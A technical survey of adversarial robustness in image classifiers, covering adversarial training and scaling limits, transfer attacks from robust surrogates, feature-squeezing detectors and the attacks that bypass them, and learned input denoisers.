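Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images don't behave like this. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels. In the CIFAR-10 training set it was 0.212, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. In a subset of ImageNet it was 0.180, but only after they removed a few duplicate and very noisy images.

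They then prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation smaller than r. This classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. With the CIFAR-10 separation, a cat picture that an attacker has moved by 0.031 is at most 0.031 from the nearest possible cat and at least 0.181 from any other class. The theorem does not apply to the toy task because its normal distributions overlap.

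The proof shows that a robust classifier exists, but building it would require knowing every possible cat picture. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for every task in a certain family, a perfectly robust classifier exists and an algorithm can learn a perfectly accurate classifier from data. Yet any learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family.

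Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to current training methods, and their own results are consistent with this. Their PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10 reached about 93% robust accuracy on the training images but only 43.5% on the test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3% with no loss of clean accuracy, but it didn't help plain PGD training. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that robust self-training, which also learns from the model's own labels for unlabelled examples, removes the trade-off in noiseless linear regression, a much simpler setting than an image network.

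### More data, and when to stop

Training a robust classifier can take far more examples than training an ordinary one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two classes of points scattered around opposite centres in d dimensions. Each coordinate of a centre is about 1 in size, and the noise added to it has a standard deviation of roughly d^¼. One example is enough to learn a linear classifier with 99% clean accuracy, but withstanding ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε takes about ε²√d examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

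A rough calculation shows where this comes from. Suppose the learner averages n examples to get the classifier's weights. Each weight then holds about 1 of signal and σ/√n of noise. The signal adds up to a score of about d in favour of the correct label. The attacker pushes every coordinate against its weight, noise included, and so lowers the score by about ε · d · σ/√n. The learner therefore needs

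d > ε · d · σ/√n, or n > ε²σ² ≈ ε²√d

The attacker can use noise that cancels out on clean inputs. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, not just averaging. Its proof needs only one perturbation per class, so an attacker in this setting could succeed without seeing the classifier, as in a transfer attack.

Adversarially trained networks fit their training images far better than new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured how much robustness they lose when training runs too long. On CIFAR-10, robust error, the share of test images misclassified under PGD, fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

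Early stopping accounted for much of the progress that researchers had credited to new methods. The reported robust error for TRADES was 43.4%, about the same as for PGD training stopped at its best point. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. They chose the stopping point using the test set, which makes the early-stopping results look slightly better than they should. Penalties on large weights and altered training images did no better than early stopping. Extra unlabelled data sometimes did, which is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result.

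### Scaling and the predicted ceiling

Large supplies of generated images ease the shortage of data, but they don't make training cheap. With a ten-step attack, each update costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more spending could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the loss:

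L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of images. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Lower-quality generated images increase both B and E.

The fit showed that earlier trainers had used networks too large for their data. A network of 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computing as the previous record, reached 71.59% robust accuracy. The previous record was 70.69%, with 267 million weights. Using more computing gave 73.71%, which is still the best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench that has held up.

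The same curves level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading graphics processors. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations, so scaling the current method will not close the gap.

To compare the best model with people, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team, along with GPT-4, label the 2,629 perturbed images that had fooled it. Assuming the people would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%. The team judged 727 images invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. On 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. With the invalid images removed, the model scores 79.49% and the people 96.46%.

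I would not make much of two figures near 90% agreeing.

One comes from extending a curve over about nine orders of magnitude of computing power, and the other from three researchers on the project. But the deceptive images weaken the argument based on separated classes. If a change of 8/255 can turn a horse into what people see as another animal, the classes lie closer together than the photographs in the dataset suggest. This affects fewer than 3% of the test images, so accuracy could still rise well above 73.71%.

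Ordinary training on more data makes image models somewhat more robust to visible changes in an image. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models, mostly without adversarial training, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered test images with masks, corruptions, artistic styles and other visible changes, and measured the share of previously correct answers that became wrong. Ten times more training data lowered that share by 3.2 percentage points on average, and a tenfold larger model lowered it by 13.4. The data figure isn't adjusted for model size, and models trained on larger datasets tend to be larger. Careful selection of training images also mattered. DINOv2, which used a curated dataset, did best, slightly ahead of models trained on about 155 times as much data. None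 of these attacks used a surrogate model's gradients, so the results are weak evidence about robustness to transferred perturbations.

### Changes the training didn't cover

The min-max objective covers only perturbations within the chosen budget and norm. Protection declines gradually beyond that budget. In *Defense That Attacks*, a ResNet-50 trained at 2/255 had 60.6% clean accuracy. Under white-box PGD, its accuracy fell to 31.5% at 2/255, 13.2% at 4/255 and 8.2% at 5/255.

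Adversarial training in one norm also leaves a model exposed to some attacks in another. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by about sixteen times as much as an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 does. Some robustness may still carry over, as it did for the billion-image models that gained about 14 points in the ℓ2 norm.

Patches and rotations go much further outside the ℓ∞ budget used in training. A sticker that covers 2% of a picture can turn black pixels white, a change about 32 times the budget. Rotating a picture by a few degrees causes similarly large changes along every sharp edge, although a person barely notices. Among natural corruptions, faint noise looks a lot like the perturbations used in training, but fog lowers the contrast of the whole image, so adversarial training should help more with noise than with fog.

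A trainer who expects several threats can make a perturbed version of every image for each threat, then train on all the versions or only on the one with the highest loss. Researchers have tried variants of this method since at least 2019. Each added threat needs its own attack during training, which adds to an already heavy computational load, and the training still doesn't cover threats the trainer didn't anticipate.

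Training on altered images can bring only a narrow benefit. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on images with coloured geometric masks, and the networks learned to handle new mask shapes but not new mask colours, even though people still recognised more than 93% of masked images in a ten-way test. The researchers used ordinary training, which doesn't search for the worst mask, so a min-max version might generalise better.

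### Why robust models make good surrogates

Adversarial training can also help the attacker. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) made targeted perturbations on versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the ℓ2 budget of their adversarial training. The table shows how often ordinary target models gave the attacker's chosen label at a perturbation size of 16/255. CLIP is a model that learned to match images with captions.

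| Training of the surrogate | VGG-16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 0.1 | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 1 | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Spread over a 224 × 224 colour image, a budget of 0.1 changes each value by only about a fifteenth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. Yet training the surrogate with this budget nearly doubled the attack's success rate on VGG-16 and raised it more than eightfold on ViT. Springer and colleagues think that a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every other network, while an ordinary one also relies on fragile features of its own. A surrogate that is too robust ignores fragile features that ordinary targets still use, so the attack doesn't exploit them. Against adversarially trained targets, attacks succeeded more often when the surrogate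 was more robust.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, describe the best perturbation budget for adversarially training a surrogate as a balance between two effects. A larger budget makes the surrogate smoother, meaning that its gradient changes more slowly as the input moves, so an attack perturbation depends less on the exact shape of one model's loss. But it also makes the surrogate's gradients less like those of an ordinary target. They suspect this is because adversarial examples pull the training data away from natural images. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) calls slightly robust surrogates an accepted choice for targeted attacks.

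*Defense That Attacks* tested the effect across more architectures. The researchers adversarially trained 36 networks at 2/255 with a method that needs less computation because it reuses each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the weights. For the transfer test, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images at 16/255, using momentum and gradients averaged over copies of each image ranging from black to full brightness. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

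| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarial training helped the targets against ordinary surrogates but left them worse off against surrogates trained the same way. The 13.16% is less alarming than it sounds because the attack's budget was eight times the training budget, and these networks already had little white-box accuracy left at 5/255 and a clean accuracy of only about 59% to 69%. Switching to robust surrogates gained the attacker just six points against ordinary targets.

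Transfer from robust models depends heavily on the perturbation budget. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that at 16/255, plain PGD on a robust vision transformer fooled ordinary models 78.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The surrogates had different architectures, so the difference can't be attributed to training alone. At 4/255, perturbations made on a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time, and transfer between robust models ranged from 1.4% to 13.6%. Those rates between robust models were still a tenth to a third of what a white-box attack achieved on the same targets, whereas the share was under 4% for perturbations transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 to other ordinary models.

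A likely reason for the difference is that large perturbations made on robust models damage the visible content of the image. *Defense That Attacks* found that its robust DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs of an ostrich, while the ordinary one relied more on feathers and background. A perturbation that disrupts the bird's shape should make the image harder for any model to classify, and sometimes for people too, as three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team found when they labelled such images. Small perturbations can do less of this damage.

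### Publishing robust models

Releasing a robust model gives attackers a better surrogate, particularly against operators who use the same defence. But withholding models would achieve little now, because RobustBench already distributes many and a capable attacker can train a slightly robust network. Zhang, Hu and colleagues built strong surrogates without adversarial training, by penalising large gradients and looking for solutions that small changes to the weights hardly affect. Their attacks also worked on three commercial services.

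Keeping weights secret would also hurt defenders, because outside researchers need them to find masked gradients and PubDef depends on public robust models for its training perturbations. The case for caution in deployment is stronger. An operator who uses a published checkpoint unchanged gives every attacker white-box access. An operator who trains a private model with a public recipe should test it against attacks crafted on surrogates trained with the same recipe. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* adds that switching randomly among several robust models may not help, because one perturbation can work on all of them.

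## Feature squeezing: removing detail from the input

Adversarial training, PubDef and the trigger all change how the network learns. An operator with a trained network can instead change the images it receives. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) passes each image through simple fixed operations that remove detail, called squeezers, and checks whether the network's answer stays the same.

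Feature squeezing is based on the idea that images hold far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers exploit the excess. For example, a greyscale pixel can take 256 values. Rounding it to black or white maps 128 values to each, which removes any perturbation that keeps the pixel in the same half of the scale. This leaves the attacker with far fewer distinct perturbations to choose from.

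### Rounding and smoothing

To reduce a pixel value x between 0 and 1 to i bits, the operator computes

round(x · (2^i − 1)) / (2^i − 1)

With i = 1, this rounds each pixel to 0 or 1. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0 to 0.3, the change has no effect because both values round to 0. But raising a pixel from 0.45 to 0.55 turns it from black to white, which is ten times the attacker's original change. One-bit rounding suits MNIST because nearly all of its pixels are close to 0 or 1.

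Rounding does less on photographs because their pixels take values all along the scale. With four bits, neighbouring levels are 1/15 apart, or 17/255. If an attacker brightens every pixel by 8/255, about 8 in 17 of them cross a rounding boundary and jump by 17/255, while the others don't change. Rounding makes the perturbation less even, but the average change is still 8/255, so it should mainly stop perturbations that only just worked.

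Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. If eight pixels in a 3 × 3 window have the value 0.2 and an attacker sets the ninth to 1, the median is still 0.2. If the attacker raises all nine by 0.03, the median rises by 0.03 too. The method therefore works best against large changes to a few pixels.

Non-local smoothing replaces each small patch of an image with a weighted average of similar patches from a wider area, such as other parts of the same sky. Random noise tends to cancel out, while edges stay sharp.

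Xu and colleagues tested squeezers against up to eleven attacks per dataset, with 100 images for each attack. The table shows clean accuracy and the average accuracy under attack when the network classifies only the squeezed image.

| Squeezer | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 2.27% | 69.70% | 2.78% |
| Rounding to 5 bits | 94.55% | 20.55% | 69.40% | 30.56% |
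| Rounding to 4 bits | 93.11% | 44.82% | 68.00% | 52.11% |
| Median, 2 × 2 window | 89.29% | 77.27% | 65.40% | 68.11% |
| Non-local smoothing | 91.18% | 53.00% | 65.40% | 57.11% |

Accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy here because the network had originally classified all the attacked images correctly. On MNIST, one-bit rounding raised average accuracy under attack from 13.00% to 62.70% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

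Many of these attacks search for the smallest perturbation that works. The short note *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) covers three such attacks. It reports that a 2 × 2 median filter cut the success rate of targeted attacks from nearly 100% to below 6%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the attacks fail partly because they change the input so little. If a perturbation moves an input only just across the decision boundary, filtering can easily move it back.

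Squeezing every image and using only the model's prediction for the squeezed version also gives attackers a new way to fool the model. Xu and colleagues describe an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51. It looks uniformly grey to a person, but one-bit rounding can turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. They therefore recommend using squeezers only as part of a detector, and OWASP also lists them that way.

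### How the detector works

The detector compares the network's answers on the original and the squeezed image:

1. Run the network on the original image and on a copy from each squeezer. Each run gives a vector of probabilities, one for each label.
2. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its vector and the original's. This is the ℓ1 distance, which runs from 0 for identical answers to 2 for complete and confident disagreement.
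3. Take the largest of these distances as the image's score.
4. Reject the image if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, return the network's answer on the original image.

In this example with invented numbers, a network labels images as cat, dog or frog, and its input is a perturbed picture of a cat. The network gives probabilities of (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) for the perturbed picture itself, (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) for a rounded copy and (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) for a median-smoothed copy. The distances between the first prediction and the other two are 0.10 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.20 and 0.80 + 0.80 + 0 = 1.60. The score is the larger distance, 1.60, which exceeds the threshold of 1.14 that Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, so the detector would reject this image.

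Taking the largest distance means that only one squeezer has to work against a given attack, which matters because the operator doesn't know which attack is coming. It also means that an unaltered image's score comes from whichever squeezer changes the model's prediction the most.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only unaltered images, at a level that no more than 5% of them exceeded. The threshold varied greatly between datasets. On MNIST it could be as low as 0.0029, because squeezing hardly affects an ordinary digit.

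The detector measures how much the network's prediction changes after squeezing and flags the input if this distance exceeds a threshold. It can miss an adversarial example even if squeezing changes the predicted label, because the distance may still be below the threshold. More seriously, it misses any perturbation that survives squeezing. If the network classifies both the original and the squeezed copies of an adversarial image as a dog, the distance is close to zero and the detector treats the image as normal.

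### Detection rates

The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples that the best combination of squeezers detected. For attacks with two versions, which used different target labels, it gives both rates. DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary, and JSMA changes only a few pixels. The ℓ0 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the number of changed pixels.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
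|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| Iterative FGSM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | not tested | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ | 100%, 100% | 98.1%, 100% | 97.9%, 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 91.5%, 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ0 | 91.1%, 93.8% | 98.1%, 100% | 98.2%, 100% |
| JSMA | 100%, 100% | 83.7%, 88.5% | not tested |
| All attacks | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
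| False positives on unaltered images | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

The detector missed four out of five FGSM examples on CIFAR-10, although FGSM is the simplest attack in the table. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because FGSM and its iterative version make larger perturbations than the more refined attacks. Even so, the FGSM budget was only about 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, well below the 16/255 common in research on transfer attacks. The detection rate for each attack is also based on only about 50 images.

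When attacks are rare, a detector that catches 85% of them can still raise far more false alarms than it catches attacks. Suppose a service receives a million images a day and 100 of them are adversarial. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector would catch about 85 attacks and reject about 50,000 legitimate images. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers the detection rate. When Xu and colleagues lowered the false-positive rate to 1.28% on CIFAR-10, the detection rate fell to 61.9%. On MNIST, with a false-positive rate of 0.40%, the detection rate fell to 78.8%.

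The base network also affects detection. In their note on Carlini and Wagner's attacks, Xu and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of only 78.3%, and the detector flagged 20% of unaltered images. They had set the threshold for overall accuracy instead of a low false-positive rate, but they mainly blame the network, whose answers were already unstable.

The detector also flagged 20% to 25% of the adversarial examples that had failed to fool the network. These flags could help an operator notice an attacker who hasn't yet succeeded, including a transfer attacker whose early submissions don't work.

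### What the attacker knew

In these tests, the attacker had the network's weights but didn't know that the operator was squeezing the inputs. As in a transfer attack, the attacker made each perturbation on one system, the bare network, and submitted it to another, the network with its detector. The bare network is close to an ideal surrogate, much like the base model in the attack on the neural ODE block.

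A real transfer attacker has a worse surrogate, so more of the perturbations would fail even without the detector. But those that succeed would probably be harder to detect. The smallest perturbations rarely transfer, so a transfer attacker has good reason to use larger ones than the Carlini–Wagner attacks in this test used. Input-transformation attacks also favour perturbations that survive changes to the image.

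Crawford and colleagues found that small flips, crops and colour changes easily disrupt perturbations that fool only one model. Squeezers work differently, but this finding suggests that a squeezing detector is best at catching the perturbations least likely to transfer.

### Combining squeezing with adversarial training

A squeezer changes only the input, so an operator can put one in front of an adversarially trained network. Xu and colleagues tried this on all 10,000 MNIST test images, using one-bit rounding as a filter. Against FGSM at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network with rounding reached 93.03% accuracy, slightly more than the 92.38% for a network trained on FGSM examples at the same ε.

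PGD training did better than rounding at ε = 0.2 and 0.3. At ε = 0.4, which is larger than the perturbations used in its training, the PGD-trained network fell to 14.84% accuracy, while the ordinary network with rounding kept 87.60%. Combining PGD training with rounding kept accuracy at 94.21%.

The filter still works at a budget of 0.4 because a black pixel raised to 0.4 still rounds to black. This protection disappears once the budget exceeds 0.5, and photographs never have it. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the two defences would work together on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

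### Attackers who know about the detector

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one, with feature squeezing as one of their cases. They assumed an attacker who knows the network and the defence. This attacker succeeded against the combined detector on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried. The table shows the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbations the attacker needed.

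| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median smoothing, 2 × 2 window | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Detector using both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Rounding made attacks harder, but median smoothing hardly did. On CIFAR-10, beating the detector took less distortion than beating rounding alone. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.601, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by only about 3/255. The adversarial images had a lower average detector score than unaltered ones (0.168 against 0.225), so lowering the detection threshold wouldn't have separated them.

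He and colleagues also combined three unrelated detectors and found that the attacker needed only 60% more distortion than with no detector. One reason is that examples made to evade one detector also evaded another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

Xu and colleagues replied in the final version of their paper that Warren He and colleagues had tested an earlier detector with a threshold of about 0.31, and that the MNIST threshold was now 0.0029. Against the new detector, the same attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label would do, and on 44% or 24%, depending on how the target was chosen, when it had to produce a particular label. Using a random rounding cutoff reduced these rates to 17%, 16% and 8%, but they rose to 47%, 35% and 29% when the attacker prepared for several cutoffs at once.

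Xu and colleagues also object that many of the successful images were no longer recognisable. When they clipped the perturbations to 0.3, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they clipped perturbations that the attack had found without a limit. An attack that searched within the limit might have found others that worked. On MNIST the defence may still hold at 0.3, since few pixels are near the cutoff. They did not run the adaptive attack on colour images.

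### Stronger attacks by attackers who don't know

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, showed that an attacker can bypass feature squeezing without knowing about the detector. They ran existing attacks on the undefended networks at higher strength. For Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, strength is the margin by which a wrong label must outscore the correct one. The table shows the results of untargeted attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images against the full detector, which combines rounding with both kinds of smoothing.

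| Attack | Success rate | Average largest change to a colour value |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, margin 10 | 32% | 8/255 |
| Carlini–Wagner, margin 30 | 78% | 19/255 |
| Carlini–Wagner, margin 50 | 96% | 33/255 |
| Carlini–Wagner, margin 70 | 100% | 62/255 |
| Iterative FGSM | 100% | 18/255 |

Xu and colleagues had used a margin of 10 and an iterative FGSM budget of 2/255. Sharma and Chen judge that the stronger CIFAR-10 examples still have little visible distortion. On MNIST, iterative FGSM needed a budget of 0.9 to reach its full success rate. That budget visibly distorts the digits, so the detector did limit what the attacker could achieve with inconspicuous changes.

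The last row matters most for transfer attacks. Its budget of 18/255 is only slightly more than the 16/255 that transfer attackers commonly use, and at that size plain iterative FGSM evaded the detector every time. The attack computed its perturbations from the target's own weights. Perturbations computed from a surrogate would fool the network less often, but there is little reason to expect the detector to catch those that do fool it.

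### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Feature squeezing is one of many detectors that failed in this way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten others and found that many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker didn't know a detector was in use. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that detection isn't much easier than classifying perturbed images correctly, although researchers had turned to it because it seemed easier.

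Call a detector robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts x with the correct label and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly perturbed image z, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return that label.

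If the attacker moved x by at most ε/2, the search must find an input the detector accepts, because x is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector is robust over that distance, so any label it gives there is correct. The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

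The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives any other input within ε/2 a different label, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

Searching every input within ε/2 is infeasible for a large network, so the constructed classifier is impractical, but Tramèr uses it to check published results. If a detector's reported performance implies a classifier far more robust than any known, either its designers have made an unrecognised breakthrough or their tests were too weak. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied such a classifier. One detector was reported to have at least 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, when the best classifier had 30% at half that distance. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that did not take the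 detector into account.

This check assumes that unlimited computing at the moment of classification wouldn't by itself produce much better classifiers. Tramèr argues that data is the bottleneck, citing Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robustness can require far more examples. Bartoldson and colleagues have since raised robust accuracy by using more computing, but they used it during training, and with far more images. Results for certified detectors and classifiers fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255 and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

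Feature squeezing is among the 12, with an estimated robust accuracy of at least 67% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 distance of 1.0, against 54% for the best classifier at 0.5. The 67% looks doubtful. Tramèr estimates a detector's robust accuracy by subtracting its false positives, its missed attacks and the network's ordinary errors from 100%. The network had about 70% top-1 accuracy and the detector had 8.3% false positives, so even perfect detection would give only about 61%. The 67% seems to rest on top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's top five guesses. With top-1 accuracy and the reported detection rate, the estimate is about 47%, which wouldn't have raised suspicion. The attacks by He and colleagues and by Sharma and Chen are better grounds for doubting the detector.

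The theorem concerns the worst perturbation within the budget, so it doesn't rule out a detector that reliably catches perturbations made on surrogate models but misses others. PubDef is similarly selective, since it resists transferred perturbations but is vulnerable to white-box attacks. Determining whether feature squeezing is such a detector requires experiments.

### Tests on transferred perturbations and later uses

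Researchers who design transfer attacks often test them against bit-depth reduction. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) tested seven attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Against a classifier with bit-depth reduction, iterative FGSM with momentum succeeded 33.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the paper's own attack, ResPA.

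Against three undefended convolutional networks, the momentum attack succeeded 48% to 60% of the time and ResPA 75% to 80%. If the classifier behind the filter was about as vulnerable as these, rounding stopped between 14 and 26 out of every 100 attacks. That is a useful benefit for a step that takes so little computation, but most of ResPA's successful attacks still get through.

In *Latent Danger Zone* (2025), bit-depth reduction did better than more elaborate defences. The paper's adversarial examples, made for CIFAR-10 on a ResNet-50, succeeded 45.15% of the time against bit-depth reduction, 65.40% against JPEG compression, which also discards fine detail, and more than 80% against two learned methods of cleaning the input.

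*A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) looks beyond classification to models that label every pixel or locate objects. Rounding to six bits and light JPEG compression had little effect on transferred perturbations in these tasks, but the settings were mild. Six-bit levels are only about 4/255 apart, so rounding can't remove a change larger than that.

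All of these tests used rounding as a plain filter, which Xu and colleagues advise against. The tests measured how often a perturbation still fooled the classifier after rounding, but not how often a detector would have flagged it.

Audio and text can also be squeezed by removing detail that the model can usually do without. Xu and colleagues point to earlier work in which lowering a recording's sampling rate helped against adversarial voice commands, and to a proposal to correct the spelling of comments before a toxicity filter processes them.

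*VisualJevBench* (2026) tested median filtering, colour reduction, JPEG compression and resizing on models that take an image and return a choice, a score or a box around an object. The attacks were visible manipulations, such as added text, misleading highlights and rotation, which the attackers tuned by querying the model. On average, the four filters stopped between 18% and 28% of the attacks that had worked. Median filtering stopped the most, but it also made 13.89% of the correct boxes wrong. The attackers did not try to get around the filters, and a median over a few neighbouring pixels can hardly remove a line of text or undo a rotation.

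## Cleaning the input with a learned model

A squeezer applies the same operation to every image, so it removes real detail along with the perturbation. Purification replaces the squeezer with a network trained to remove only the perturbation. The first results looked excellent, but most got much worse once attackers took the purifier into account.

### The high-level guided denoiser

One way to train a denoiser is to penalise the pixel-by-pixel difference between its output and the clean image. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* and found that it removed much of the perturbation but often did little to improve the classifier's accuracy. On perturbations of 16/255 made on Inception v3, that network's accuracy was 13.8% with the denoiser and 14.4% without it. The small perturbation that remained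 grew from layer to layer until it distorted the last layers almost as much as the full perturbation did.

Their high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) compares what the classifier computes instead of the pixels:

1. Perturb a training image x with FGSM or iterative FGSM on one or more ordinary networks, using a budget between 1/255 and 16/255.
2. Pass the perturbed image x′ through the denoiser D, which estimates the perturbation and subtracts it.
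3. Run the classifier on the result and on the clean image, and record the activations f_l of a layer l near the output.
4. Adjust the denoiser's weights to reduce the difference, leaving the classifier's weights fixed.

loss = ‖f_l(D(x′)) − f_l(x)‖₁

The images HGD produced contained more pixel noise than the adversarial images it received. Liao and colleagues conclude that HGD removes part of the adversarial perturbation and adds a helpful perturbation of its own.

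"Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser" (HGD) tests its denoiser on perturbations made on Inception v4, which was kept out of training. At a perturbation size of 16/255, accuracy was 72.2% with HGD, compared with 41.0% for the undefended network and 62.0% for one with ensemble adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point. A version of HGD won the NIPS 2017 defence competition.

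The "white-box" tests were less demanding than their name suggests, because the attacks used the classifier's gradients and ignored the denoiser, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier as a single network. At 4/255, where HGD had scored 75.2%, accuracy fell to 0%. They needed no special technique, because the denoiser is an ordinary network with usable gradients.

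### Smoother perturbations

A transfer attacker who lacks the denoiser can't run that attack, so HGD might still have worked against transferred perturbations. It was trained on the same kind of perturbations used in its first tests, which were generated with FGSM and iterative FGSM on similar networks. Purifiers in general also benefit because almost any change to an image weakens a perturbation overfitted to one surrogate.

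Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, add that defended models seem to rely on different regions of an image than ordinary models do. Their attack therefore looks for a perturbation that works on many copies of the image, each shifted by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow. But a convolutional network responds to a slightly shifted image almost as it does to the original, so the gradients are nearly the same apart from the shift. Adding up shifted copies of one gradient amounts to blurring it with a grid of weights W:

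x′ = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

With a 15 × 15 grid, the attacker covers 225 shifts for the price of one gradient.

Suppose five neighbouring pixels have gradients of 4, −1, 3, −1 and 4. FGSM moves them up, down, up, down and up, a fine pattern that a denoiser can learn to recognise. Averaging each of the middle three gradients with its neighbours before the pixels are moved gives 2, 0.33 and 2, so all three pixels now move up. This averaging turns the perturbation into broad patches that look more like shading than noise, and a filter that removes fine detail leaves them largely intact.

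Dong and colleagues crafted perturbations against four ordinary networks at once, at 16/255, and tested them on eight defences. The table shows how often each defence misclassified the perturbed images. The attack in the middle column uses momentum and randomly resized copies of the image, and the attack in the last column adds the blur.

| Defence | FGSM | Momentum and resizing | With blurred gradients |
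|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training with three models | 27.5% | 66.0% | 84.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training with four models | 23.7% | 63.3% | 82.7% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 13.4% | 45.9% | 78.0% |
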